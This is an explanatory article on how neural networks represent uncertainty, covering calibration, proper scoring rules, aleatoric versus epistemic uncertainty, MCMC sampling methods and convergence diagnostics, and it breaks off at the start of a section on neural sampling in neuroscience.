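# Sampling and learned policies as ways for neural networks to represent uncertainty

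## What it means for a deterministic network to be uncertain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training runs the function on many examples and shifts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so the same input gives the same output.

Users still want a deterministic network to express doubt. A medical classifier should treat a blurred scan differently from a clear one, and a chatbot should not state a guess as if it were a fact. Researchers disagree about whether this requires randomness. Some hold that a network represents what it does not know by drawing random samples, while others train it to output a probability and see no need for samples. Much of their vocabulary comes from statistics and weather forecasting and predates neural networks.

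Take a classifier that chooses between two answers, A and B. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (replacing negative values with zero, for instance) and passes the results on. The last layer produces one score for each answer, $z_A$ and $z_B$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

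$$p(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

A deterministic network uses a fixed rule to turn evidence into a probability, but the outcome remains uncertain. Scores of 0.85 and 0 give $p(A) = 0.70$, and a second run on the same image gives 0.70 again. Similarly, an insurer's mortality table lists the same chance of death for every 60-year-old smoker, however often a clerk looks it up.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes point-wise outputs, such as "dog" or "21 degrees", from distribution outputs. A deterministic network can produce either kind. For a continuous quantity, it can have two output units, one for the mean of a bell curve and one for its variance, so that the forecast becomes 21 degrees give or take 2. These numbers may not be reliable, however, since the softmax turns any scores into numbers that sum to one, even the scores of an untrained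 network.

### Reported and enacted probabilities

Two networks can represent the same 0.7 probability that the answer to a question is A, one by stating it and the other by how often it answers A. The first always outputs "0.7 for A". The second outputs only an answer, which over many runs is A 70% of the time because each run uses a random number (in practice usually a pseudorandom one, computed from a seed).

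The difference shows up when somebody wants to read the number. One run of the first network is enough. One run of the second yields an A or a B, which is compatible with almost any probability. After $n$ independent runs, the share of A's estimates the underlying probability with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

which is about 0.046 for 100 runs. An observer who counts 70 A's therefore knows only that the probability probably lies somewhere between 0.61 and 0.79. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,100 runs. Travel in the other direction is cheap: anyone who has the reported 0.7 can enact it with a single random draw.

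That asymmetry favours reporting when there are two possible answers. It weakens when the possible answers are whole paragraphs, because there are too many to list with a probability for each, and drawing a few examples may be the only practical way to see what the distribution contains.

A language model combines the two modes. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a small program around it then draws one. A user can also ask the model to state a probability in words, but the stated figure may not match the draws. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this gap. When models were told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, they repeated the figure correctly when asked, but the probabilities from which they drew simulated tosses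 did not match it. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, Llama-2-13B-chat put more than 60% of its probability on 5. That model dates from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the formal version. Write $p(x)$ for the probability stated on input $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it ever states,

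$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

The definition concerns groups of cases. Nobody can observe the true probability behind a single case, so a test has to pool cases with similar forecasts and count. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

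$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). It is overconfident by 10 points in the first bin and underconfident by 5 in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

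Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the forecasts are binned. Wide bins let overconfident and underconfident cases cancel out, while narrow bins hold so few cases that their observed frequencies are noisy. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing the number of bins can reverse how the usual confidence-based error ranks predictors. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who states the true probability on each of $T$ occasions receives an ECE of at least 1/3, while one who says 0.5 every time gets an error that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. This can happen when every true probability is slightly different, because each group of equal forecasts then contains a single outcome, whose frequency can only be 0 or 1. A small difference in ECE between two systems is therefore weak evidence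 about which is better calibrated.

Even if calibration could be measured perfectly, there would be a larger problem, which is that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. These forecasts lack sharpness, which means that their probabilities are not close to 0% or 100%.

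*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show that forecasters can pass a standard calibration check without being ideal. On each of 10,000 occasions, a number $\mu$, representing the current state of the atmosphere, was drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome was then drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw $\mu$ and forecast the curve that the outcome was drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignored $\mu$ and always forecast a curve with mean 0 and variance 2, the long-run distribution of outcomes. The check is whether a tenth of outcomes land in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next tenth, and so on. Both forecasters passed, as did two others with deliberate errors built in. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest,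 or most concentrated, forecasts among those that are calibrated.

Always putting calibration first when comparing forecasters can also mislead. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a slightly miscalibrated rain forecaster who can tell wetter days from drier ones. In every decision problem, acting on this forecaster's predictions does at least as well on average as acting on those of a calibrated forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain.

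### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule assesses calibration and sharpness together by penalizing each forecast once the outcome is known. Two standard rules are the Brier score and the log score. If $p$ is the stated probability of an event and $y$ is again 1 or 0, the Brier score is $(p-y)^2$. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Such a rule is called strictly proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest if and only if the forecaster states the true probability $q$.

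One line of algebra for each score proves it:

$$\text{Brier:}\quad q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

$$\text{Log:}\quad \frac{d}{dp}\bigl[-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)\bigr] = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

In the expected Brier score, $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the forecast $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p$ equals the true probability $q$, so the score is lowest there. The expected log score also has its minimum at $p = q$, because its slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

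Other penalties that look just as reasonable can reward misreporting. Under the absolute error $|p-y|$, a forecaster who believes 0.7 minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 1. Small changes to a good rule can cause the same problem. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that the log score stops being proper if the designer floors the probability at 0.001 to avoid infinite penalties. If an event has a true chance of 0.0005, forecasts of 0.0005 and zero then get the same penalty when it happens, but zero gets a smaller one when it doesn't, so zero is the better forecast to report.

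The Brier score also shows the weakness of the rain forecaster, who says 30% every day and receives an average penalty of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Suppose a colleague can identify the two days in seven when the chance of rain is 80% and knows that it is 10% on the other five. Rain still falls on 30% of days, and both forecasters are calibrated, but the colleague's average penalty is 0.11. In the general decomposition given by Waghmare and Ziegel, the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate cases), plus the uncertainty of the outcome itself. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration and face the same outcome uncertainty, so the whole gap of 0.10 comes from discrimination.

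Under the Brier score, where lower is better, answering at random with the correct probability does worse than reporting that probability. If A is correct with probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Treating a single random answer as a forecast of 0 or 1 doubles this to 0.42. Averaging $n$ runs gives $0.21(1 + 1/n)$, or 0.2121 for 100 runs, so the loss is trivial if 100 runs are feasible. Randomness also makes the answer less accurate for a user who wants only one. Always answering A is right 70% of the time, while answering A on 70% of runs is right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

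Classifiers and language models commonly train on the log score, also called cross-entropy, which rewards a deterministic network for outputting true probabilities. But training applies this reward only on the training data, and a network can lower its average penalty while remaining badly wrong on rare kinds of input. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods of estimating probabilities on three synthetic datasets. All six were reasonably calibrated on test cases like the training data. For points far from that data, none of the deep learning methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence. Three synthetic datasets are too few to establish how common this failure is, but the results show that good calibration on familiar cases does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

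### Two ways of not knowing

A forecast of 0.5 for heads can mean that the coin is known to be fair, or that nobody has examined it. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the outcome itself, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data could reduce only the second.

Bayesian statistics represents lack of knowledge by spreading belief over hypotheses. It starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior distribution. Grefsrud and her co-authors use the example of a single coin toss. If every long-run frequency of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start and the toss comes up heads, the best-fitting frequency is 100%, which would make heads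 certain on the next toss. Averaging over all the frequencies, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives a 2/3 probability of heads instead.

For a neural network the hypotheses are settings of the weights $w$, and the same averaging gives the posterior predictive, the forecast for output $y$ on input $x$ after training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid D)\; dw$$

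The first factor comes from an ordinary run of the network with weights $w$, and the second measures how plausible those weights are given the data. Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. A common approximation draws a limited number of weight settings from the posterior, for instance by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random-walk algorithms, and averages their forecasts. But the integral is a fixed number for a given input, and a deterministic network could in principle output it.

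A single predicted probability can hide disagreement between the settings of the network's weights that were averaged to produce it. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two settings, one of which gives outcome A a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The posterior predictive is 0.7, the same as if both settings had given 0.7. The usual way to tell these cases apart uses entropy, which measures the unpredictability of an outcome in bits and equals 1 for a fair coin. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, while the two settings have entropies of 0.47 and 1 bit, or 0.73 on average. In the standard account, the 0.73 is aleatoric uncertainty and the remaining 0.15 is epistemic. If both settings had given 0.7, the epistemic part would be zero.

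*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the entropy measure can contradict the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. In region 1, the label equals the bit, so a forecast there has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the entropy measure. No amount of further data from region 0 reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from region 1 removes it completely. The definition therefore has to specify that the additional data is of the right kind.

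The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that uncertainty about a coin toss counts as aleatoric until somebody knows the coin's full physical state and can predict the landing better than chance. The two kinds are even harder to separate in practical estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews experiments in which aleatoric estimators were about as good as epistemic ones at flagging unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. The distinction remains useful for deciding whether and where to collect more data, but claims that a method has measured the two parts separately deserve more suspicion.

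### Three properties and four positions

People arguing for or against sampling often confuse three properties. Random output means only that repeated runs on the same input give different results. Fidelity to a target distribution means that the results occur with the frequencies that distribution specifies. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen.

Randomness, fidelity to a target distribution, and calibration can each occur without the others. A program that picks A or B by a fair coin toss has random output but no fidelity to a target of 70% and 30%. A procedure that samples perfectly from the posterior of a badly wrong model has fidelity, but its forecasts may still be far off. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, with no randomness, if the event happens on 30% of days. Evidence that a network's answers vary therefore doesn't show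 that they match the target distribution, and the target itself may be wrong.

There are four competing positions on how a network should represent uncertainty. Neural sampling is a hypothesis from neuroscience that the brain represents uncertainty through varying activity, with each momentary pattern being a sample from a posterior over the causes of sensory input. Many Bayesians in machine learning sample the weights instead, and average the predictions of many plausible networks. Advocates of direct computation train one fixed network to output the probability itself, and consider sampling a slow way to get the same number. In the fourth position, amortised inference with a trained sampler, the network still samples, but it learns how to turn random numbers and any new input into samples from an approximate posterior.

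## How Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from a target distribution

A program can draw from three outcomes with known probabilities using a single random number. Drawing from the posterior over a network's weights is much harder, because there are too many possible settings to list and nobody can compute the exact probability density of even one. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead uses a random walk through the settings, which requires only the relative probability of two settings. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability under the target distribution.

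### Knowing a distribution up to a constant

Bayes' rule gives the posterior for weights $w$ after data $D$ as a fraction:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any $w$. A program runs the network on the training data and multiplies the prior by the probabilities that the network gives to the correct answers. The normalising constant $Z$ requires the same calculation for every possible setting of the weights. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each of 100 weights would have $10^{100}$ points.

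Independent draws would be ideal for estimating an average such as the posterior predictive, but they are hard to get from a complicated distribution. One alternative is to draw from a simpler distribution and discard or reweight some of the draws, but Roberts and Rosenthal note in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (2004) that this works well only in particular cases.

MCMC draws samples that are not independent of one another. Nicholas Metropolis and four co-authors introduced the method in a 1953 paper, where they used it to simulate a system of idealised molecules. W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970, and it is now called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Mukherjee and Vats (2026) point out in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* that Arianna Rosenbluth, one of the 1953 co-authors, did much of the laborious programming.

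### Stationary distributions and detailed balance

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Write $P(x \to y)$ for the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$ in one step. A distribution $\pi$ is stationary for the chain if one step leaves it unchanged:

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,P(x \to y) = \pi(y) \quad \text{for every } y$$

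The designer of a sampler starts with the target $\pi$ and looks for moves that make it stationary. Checking the sum directly would mean adding up contributions from every state. Detailed balance is a stricter condition that involves only two states at a time:

$$\pi(x)\,P(x \to y) = \pi(y)\,P(y \to x)$$

If a large crowd of walkers is spread over the states in the proportions given by $\pi$, detailed balance means that as many walkers go from $x$ to $y$ at each step as from $y$ to $x$, so no state gains or loses walkers overall. Summing both sides of the detailed balance equation over $x$ proves this. The right-hand side becomes $\pi(y)$ times the total probability of moving from $y$ to any state, which is 1, and the result is the definition of a stationary distribution.

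A chain with the right stationary distribution may still fail to converge to it. Roberts and Rosenthal give two examples where the stationary distribution gives each of three states probability 1/3. In one, the chain moves at random between states 1 and 2 but can never enter or leave state 3. In the other, the chain always goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, so the starting state determines the state at every later step.

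The convergence theorem gives conditions that rule out both failures. If the chain can reach every region of positive probability from any starting point, does not move through the states in a fixed cycle, and has $\pi$ as a stationary distribution, then the distribution of its current state approaches $\pi$ from almost any starting point. Averages along the chain also approach the corresponding averages under $\pi$. The result for averages holds even for the chain that cycles, since it spends a third of its time in each state. Most MCMC algorithms easily meet all three conditions.

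### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm turns almost any method of suggesting moves into a chain with the desired target. From the current state $x$, it draws a candidate $y$ with probability $q(x \to y)$, for instance by adding a small random number to each weight. It then accepts the candidate with probability

$$\alpha(x \to y) = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(y)\,q(y \to x)}{\pi(x)\,q(x \to y)}\right)$$

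If the algorithm rejects the candidate, the chain stays at $x$ for another step, and $x$ is counted again in any average. The constant $Z$ appears in both $\pi(y)$ and $\pi(x)$ and cancels, so the algorithm never needs it. The factors of $q$ correct for moves that are proposed more often in one direction than in the other. When the proposal is symmetric, these factors cancel, leaving the 1953 rule. Under that rule, a move to a more probable state is always accepted, and a move to a state half as probable is accepted with probability 1/2.

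The proof of detailed balance takes one line. For two different states, the chain moves from $x$ to $y$ when it proposes $y$ and then accepts it, so $P(x \to y) = q(x \to y)\,\alpha(x \to y)$. Multiplying by $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi(x)\,q(x \to y)\,\alpha(x \to y) = \min\bigl(\pi(x)\,q(x \to y),\;\; \pi(y)\,q(y \to x)\bigr)$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow from $x$ to $y$ equals the flow from $y$ to $x$.

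Suppose there are three states with weights 1, 2 and 3, and that from any state the proposal picks either of the other two with probability 1/2. The target probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, but the algorithm uses only ratios of weights. A move from state 1 to state 3 goes to a larger weight, so the algorithm always accepts it, and its probability is 1/2. The reverse move has an acceptance probability of 1/3 and therefore a total probability of 1/6. The same calculation for each pair gives all the moves:

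| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| State 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| State 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The flow from state 1 to state 3 is $1/6 \times 1/2 = 1/12$, and the flow back is $1/2 \times 1/6 = 1/12$. The flow between states 1 and 2 is also 1/12 each way, and the flow between states 2 and 3 is 1/6 each way.

The chain converges quickly in this example. If it starts in state 1, its probability of being there is 0 after one step, 0.208 after two, 0.156 after three and 0.169 after four, compared with a target of 0.167. After the first step, each step divides the error by four. The rejections are essential because a chain that accepted every proposal would eventually spend a third of its time in each state, whatever the weights.

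### Proposals for many variables

With many variables, performance depends on the proposal. Random-walk Metropolis, the simplest choice, adds independent noise to every variable. Large steps nearly always land somewhere improbable, so the algorithm rejects them. Small steps explore slowly because they go in random directions. After $n$ of them, the typical distance from the start grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so covering ten times the distance takes a hundred times as many steps.

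Gibbs sampling avoids rejection by changing one variable at a time. It holds all the other variables fixed and draws a new value for the chosen one from its exact conditional distribution under the target. This is a special case of Metropolis–Hastings in which the acceptance probability is always 1. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ differ only in variable $i$, and write $r$ for the values of the others. Then

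$$\pi(x)\,q(x \to y) = \pi(r)\;\pi(x_i \mid r)\;\pi(y_i \mid r)$$

which is the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. According to the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, only specialists in spatial statistics knew the method until a 1990 paper by Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith brought it to other Bayesians. They soon realised that MCMC could handle most Bayesian inference, very little of which had been possible without it.

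Gibbs sampling is slow when variables are strongly correlated. If two variables each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, then fixing one leaves the other a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the chain explores their joint distribution in small steps. Gibbs sampling also requires conditional distributions that a program can sample from directly. Neal (2011) reports in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* that such direct sampling is infeasible for the weights of a neural network.

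### Langevin dynamics

Neural networks do have gradients, which training already computes. Langevin dynamics uses them to push the random walk towards more probable regions. For a step size $\delta$, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\delta}{2}\,\nabla \log \pi(x_t) + \sqrt{\delta}\;\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh noise drawn for each variable from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The unknown constant $Z$ again makes no difference, because it only adds a fixed number to $\log \pi$ and so has no effect on the gradient.

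The size of the noise is not a free choice. Without noise, the update is ordinary gradient ascent and stops at a peak of the distribution, so it finds the most probable setting but doesn't represent any uncertainty about it. With noise of the wrong size, it samples from the wrong distribution. This is easy to check when the target is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is then $-x$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \delta/2$ and adds noise of variance $\delta$. Setting the variance before the step equal to the variance after it gives a long-run variance of

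$$\frac{1}{1 - \delta/4}$$

This is close to the correct value of 1 when $\delta$ is small. Doubling the variance of the noise doubles the variance of the samples, so the chain would exaggerate the uncertainty.

The formula also shows that Langevin dynamics is only approximate at any practical step size. With $\delta = 0.1$ the variance is 1.03, and with $\delta = 1$ it is 1.33. Large steps explore faster but distort the result. We can correct this by treating the update as a proposal and applying the Metropolis–Hastings rule, including the factors of $q$, since a proposal that follows the gradient is not symmetric. The chain then has exactly the right stationary distribution at any step size, though steps that are too large lead to many rejections. Applying the rule requires computing the probability of all the training data at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.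 Stochastic-gradient samplers reduce this by estimating the gradient from a small batch of data.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin dynamics still wanders, because it draws fresh noise at every step and may soon undo its progress. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo keeps moving in a consistent direction for many steps. Simon Duane and three other physicists introduced it in 1987 as "hybrid Monte Carlo", for simulations of quarks and gluons. According to *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2017), Radford Neal came across it in a review article and recognised that it could work for any probabilistic system. His first statistical use of it was for neural networks.

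The method treats the current state as the position of a puck sliding without friction over a landscape whose height is $U(x) = -\log \pi(x)$, so that probable regions are valleys. Each variable also gets an artificial momentum $p$. An iteration begins by drawing every momentum from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The program then simulates the motion with a number of "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$:

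$$p \leftarrow p - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon\, p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(x)$$

An exact simulation would conserve the total energy $H = U(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}|p|^2$. The leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately, so the algorithm accepts the endpoint $(x^*, p^*)$ with probability $\min\bigl(1, e^{H(x,p) - H(x^*,p^*)}\bigr)$. In one of Neal's illustrations, 25 steps raise the energy by 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. The position may have moved a long way over those steps. With a single leapfrog step, the method is the same as Langevin dynamics with a Metropolis–Hastings correction and $\delta = \varepsilon^2$.

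The program still has to redraw the momentum at random, because otherwise the total energy would stay almost constant and the chain could never reach positions whose height exceeded its initial energy.

Neal compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with random-walk Metropolis on a bell-shaped target with 100 independent variables, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. Both methods must take small steps because of the narrowest variable, so they need many steps to cover the range of the widest. To keep computing time about equal, Neal compared 1,000 trajectories of 150 leapfrog steps each with 150,000 random-walk updates. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo rejected 13% of its proposals, compared with 75% for the random walk. Its error in the estimated mean was about ten times smaller for all but the few narrowest variables.

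The advantage grows with the number of variables. For a target made of $d$ independent copies of the same variable, Neal derives computing times that grow as $d^2$ for random-walk Metropolis, $d^{4/3}$ for corrected Langevin dynamics and $d^{5/4}$ for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Increasing $d$ from 100 to 10,000 therefore multiplies these times by 10,000, about 460 and about 320 respectively. Real posteriors are less regular than these targets, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs careful tuning. If the leapfrog step is too large for some region, the simulated energy there grows without limit. The chain may then almost never visit that region, even if it holds much of the probability.

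### What a finite chain costs

The convergence theorem describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that strong guarantees for finite runs are rare, and that in practice the algorithms' behaviour in such runs "can be almost arbitrarily bad".

A chain's early samples are biased by its starting point. In the Langevin example with $\delta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the expected position by 0.95. If a chain starts 10 standard deviations from the centre, its expected position is still 6 away after 10 steps and takes 90 steps to get within 0.1. Users therefore discard the first part of the chain, known as burn-in or warmup. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, suggest discarding about half of each chain as a default. Running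 many chains in parallel doesn't remove the need for burn-in, because averaging over chains that all start in the wrong place doesn't reduce the bias.

Even after burn-in, successive draws resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent draw would. Write $\rho_t$ for the correlation between draws that are $t$ steps apart. Vehtari and colleagues define the effective sample size of a chain with $n$ draws as

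$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \rho_t}$$

This is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well. In the simplest case the correlation falls by a constant factor at each step, so that $\rho_t = \rho^t$. The sum is then $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, 1,000 draws estimate an average about as precisely as 53 independent ones. If the draws are yes-or-no answers with a 70% chance of yes, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.063, compared with 0.014 for 1,000 independent draws. A chain's length therefore matters less than its mixing, which is how quickly it loses the influence of its starting point and visits all the probable regions.

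The effective sample size depends on what the user wants to estimate, and it is often lower for the tails of a distribution than for its centre. Margossian and Gelman argue that the relevant quantities for a neural network are its predictions rather than its individual weights.

Fairly few effective draws may be enough. Margossian and Gelman fitted a model to an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, using the number of pupils in bed each day for two weeks. In each of five runs of 4,000 draws, the median recovery time was 1.85 days. With only 40 draws per run, equivalent to about 20 independent ones, the five medians ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 days, a difference that wouldn't matter to medical staff. The 90% interval from the first long run, 1.61 to 2.12 days, would hardly narrow with more computation, because it reflects the limited data and the differences between patients. As a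 rule of thumb, 100 effective draws reduce the sampling error to a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation, and reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000.

### Chains stuck in one mode

Slow mixing is most dangerous when the target has several separate peaks, or modes. For example, an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a density midway between them about 134,000 times lower than at either peak. A chain that takes small steps and starts near −5 will probably stay there for any run of ordinary length. Its draws will then average about −5 instead of the true mean of 0, even though distant draws show little correlation and the estimated effective sample size is large.

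Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does not solve this problem. The energy barrier between the peaks is 11.8 units high, and a trajectory can cross it only if its starting potential energy and the kinetic energy from its random momentum add up to at least that much. For this target, about one trajectory in 134,000 has enough energy. Neal judges the method as vulnerable to isolated modes as other samplers that make local changes.

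The usual safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The standard measure, written $\widehat{R}$, is roughly

$$\widehat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{B}{W}}$$

where $B$ is the variance of the chains' means and $W$ is the average variance within a chain. Chains that agree give a value near 1. Two long chains stuck on opposite peaks of the mixture give $B = 50$ and $W = 1$, so $\widehat{R}$ is about 7.1, far above the limit of 1.01 that *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes as recommended practice.

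But the comparison reveals only the peaks that at least one chain has found. If each of four chains is equally likely to end up on either of two peaks, all four end up on the same one an eighth of the time, and $\widehat{R}$ is then close to 1. If a peak attracts only 5% of starting points, four chains all miss it 81% of the time. The traditional $\widehat{R}$ can also miss differences in variance. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one had a third of the variance of the others, and it did not detect the fault in any of 1,000 repetitions. Their version, which uses the ranks of the draws and also compares their spread, detected it. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, still call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

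Chains that together find all the modes can still sample them in the wrong proportions. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the probability and the other 10%. If half of the chains start near each mode and stay there, the pooled draws will split evenly between the two. Neal rejects simply combining runs that are each confined to one mode because the split depends on where the user started the chains.

### Convergence to the wrong probability

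All of these difficulties concern how closely the samples match the target distribution. Even a perfect match does not guarantee calibration, because the convergence theorem's conditions involve only the chain and its target, not whether the target matches the world.

Consider a factory where a warning light comes on for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. An engineer builds a model that assumes half of all machines are faulty. For a machine whose light is on, the weight for "faulty" is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and the weight for "sound" is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, so the model's posterior probability of a fault is 0.9. In reality only 7 machines in every 34 are faulty, or about 21%. Among machines with the light on, the true frequency of faults is

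$$\frac{7 \times 0.9}{7 \times 0.9 + 27 \times 0.1} = 0.7$$

Nobody needs MCMC for a problem with two states, but it makes the behaviour easy to follow. Let the proposal always be the other state. From "sound", the algorithm always accepts the move to "faulty". From "faulty", it accepts the move to "sound" with probability $0.05/0.45 = 1/9$. Detailed balance holds, since the flow is $0.9 \times 1/9 = 0.1$ in one direction and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ in the other. Each step divides the remaining error by nine. Successive draws have a correlation of −1/9, so by the formula above, 1,000 draws are worth 1,250 independent ones. (An effective sample size can exceed the number of draws when high and low values tend to alternate.)

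This chain passes every convergence test, but it converges to 0.9, which is wrong. After 1,000 draws the standard error is below 0.01, and more draws only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. A deterministic program that applied Bayes' rule to the same assumptions would also output 0.9, so the randomness neither caused the error nor helped correct it.

Margossian and Gelman mention a "folk theorem" among statisticians that computational problems often indicate modelling problems, and they advise checking the model before running the chain for longer. But a wrong model can also be very easy to sample from, as the factory example shows. To find the error there, the engineer has to open some machines whose lights are on and count how many are faulty.

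## The case from neuroscience: varying neural activity as samples from a belief

Neurons in the visual cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Neuroscientists have mostly treated this variability as noise that degrades the signal, but under the neural sampling hypothesis, the varying responses are a sequence of samples from a posterior.

The hypothesis builds on Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century view that the senses alone don't determine what we perceive. A small ball nearby and a large ball far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the brain has to combine the image with what it has learned about balls and distances. In Bayesian terms, the brain needs a generative model, which consists of a prior over the hidden causes (here size and distance) and the probability of each image given those causes. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the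 causes of a particular image.

Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen first suggested in 2003 that neural responses are samples from such a posterior, according to *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024). József Fiser and three co-authors developed the proposal in 2010. In the simplest version, each neuron represents one hidden cause, and its activity at a given moment represents a value of that cause. The pattern across all the neurons is one complete interpretation of the image. Over time, each pattern occurs in proportion to its posterior probability, so the spread of the activity represents the uncertainty.

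For the ball, the activity would alternate between "small and near" and "large and far". It would rarely show "small and far", so the samples preserve the dependence between size and distance even though no neuron stores a table of joint probabilities. Other neurons can estimate the average of any function $f$ of the causes $z$ from the patterns $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(n)}$ that occur in some stretch of time:

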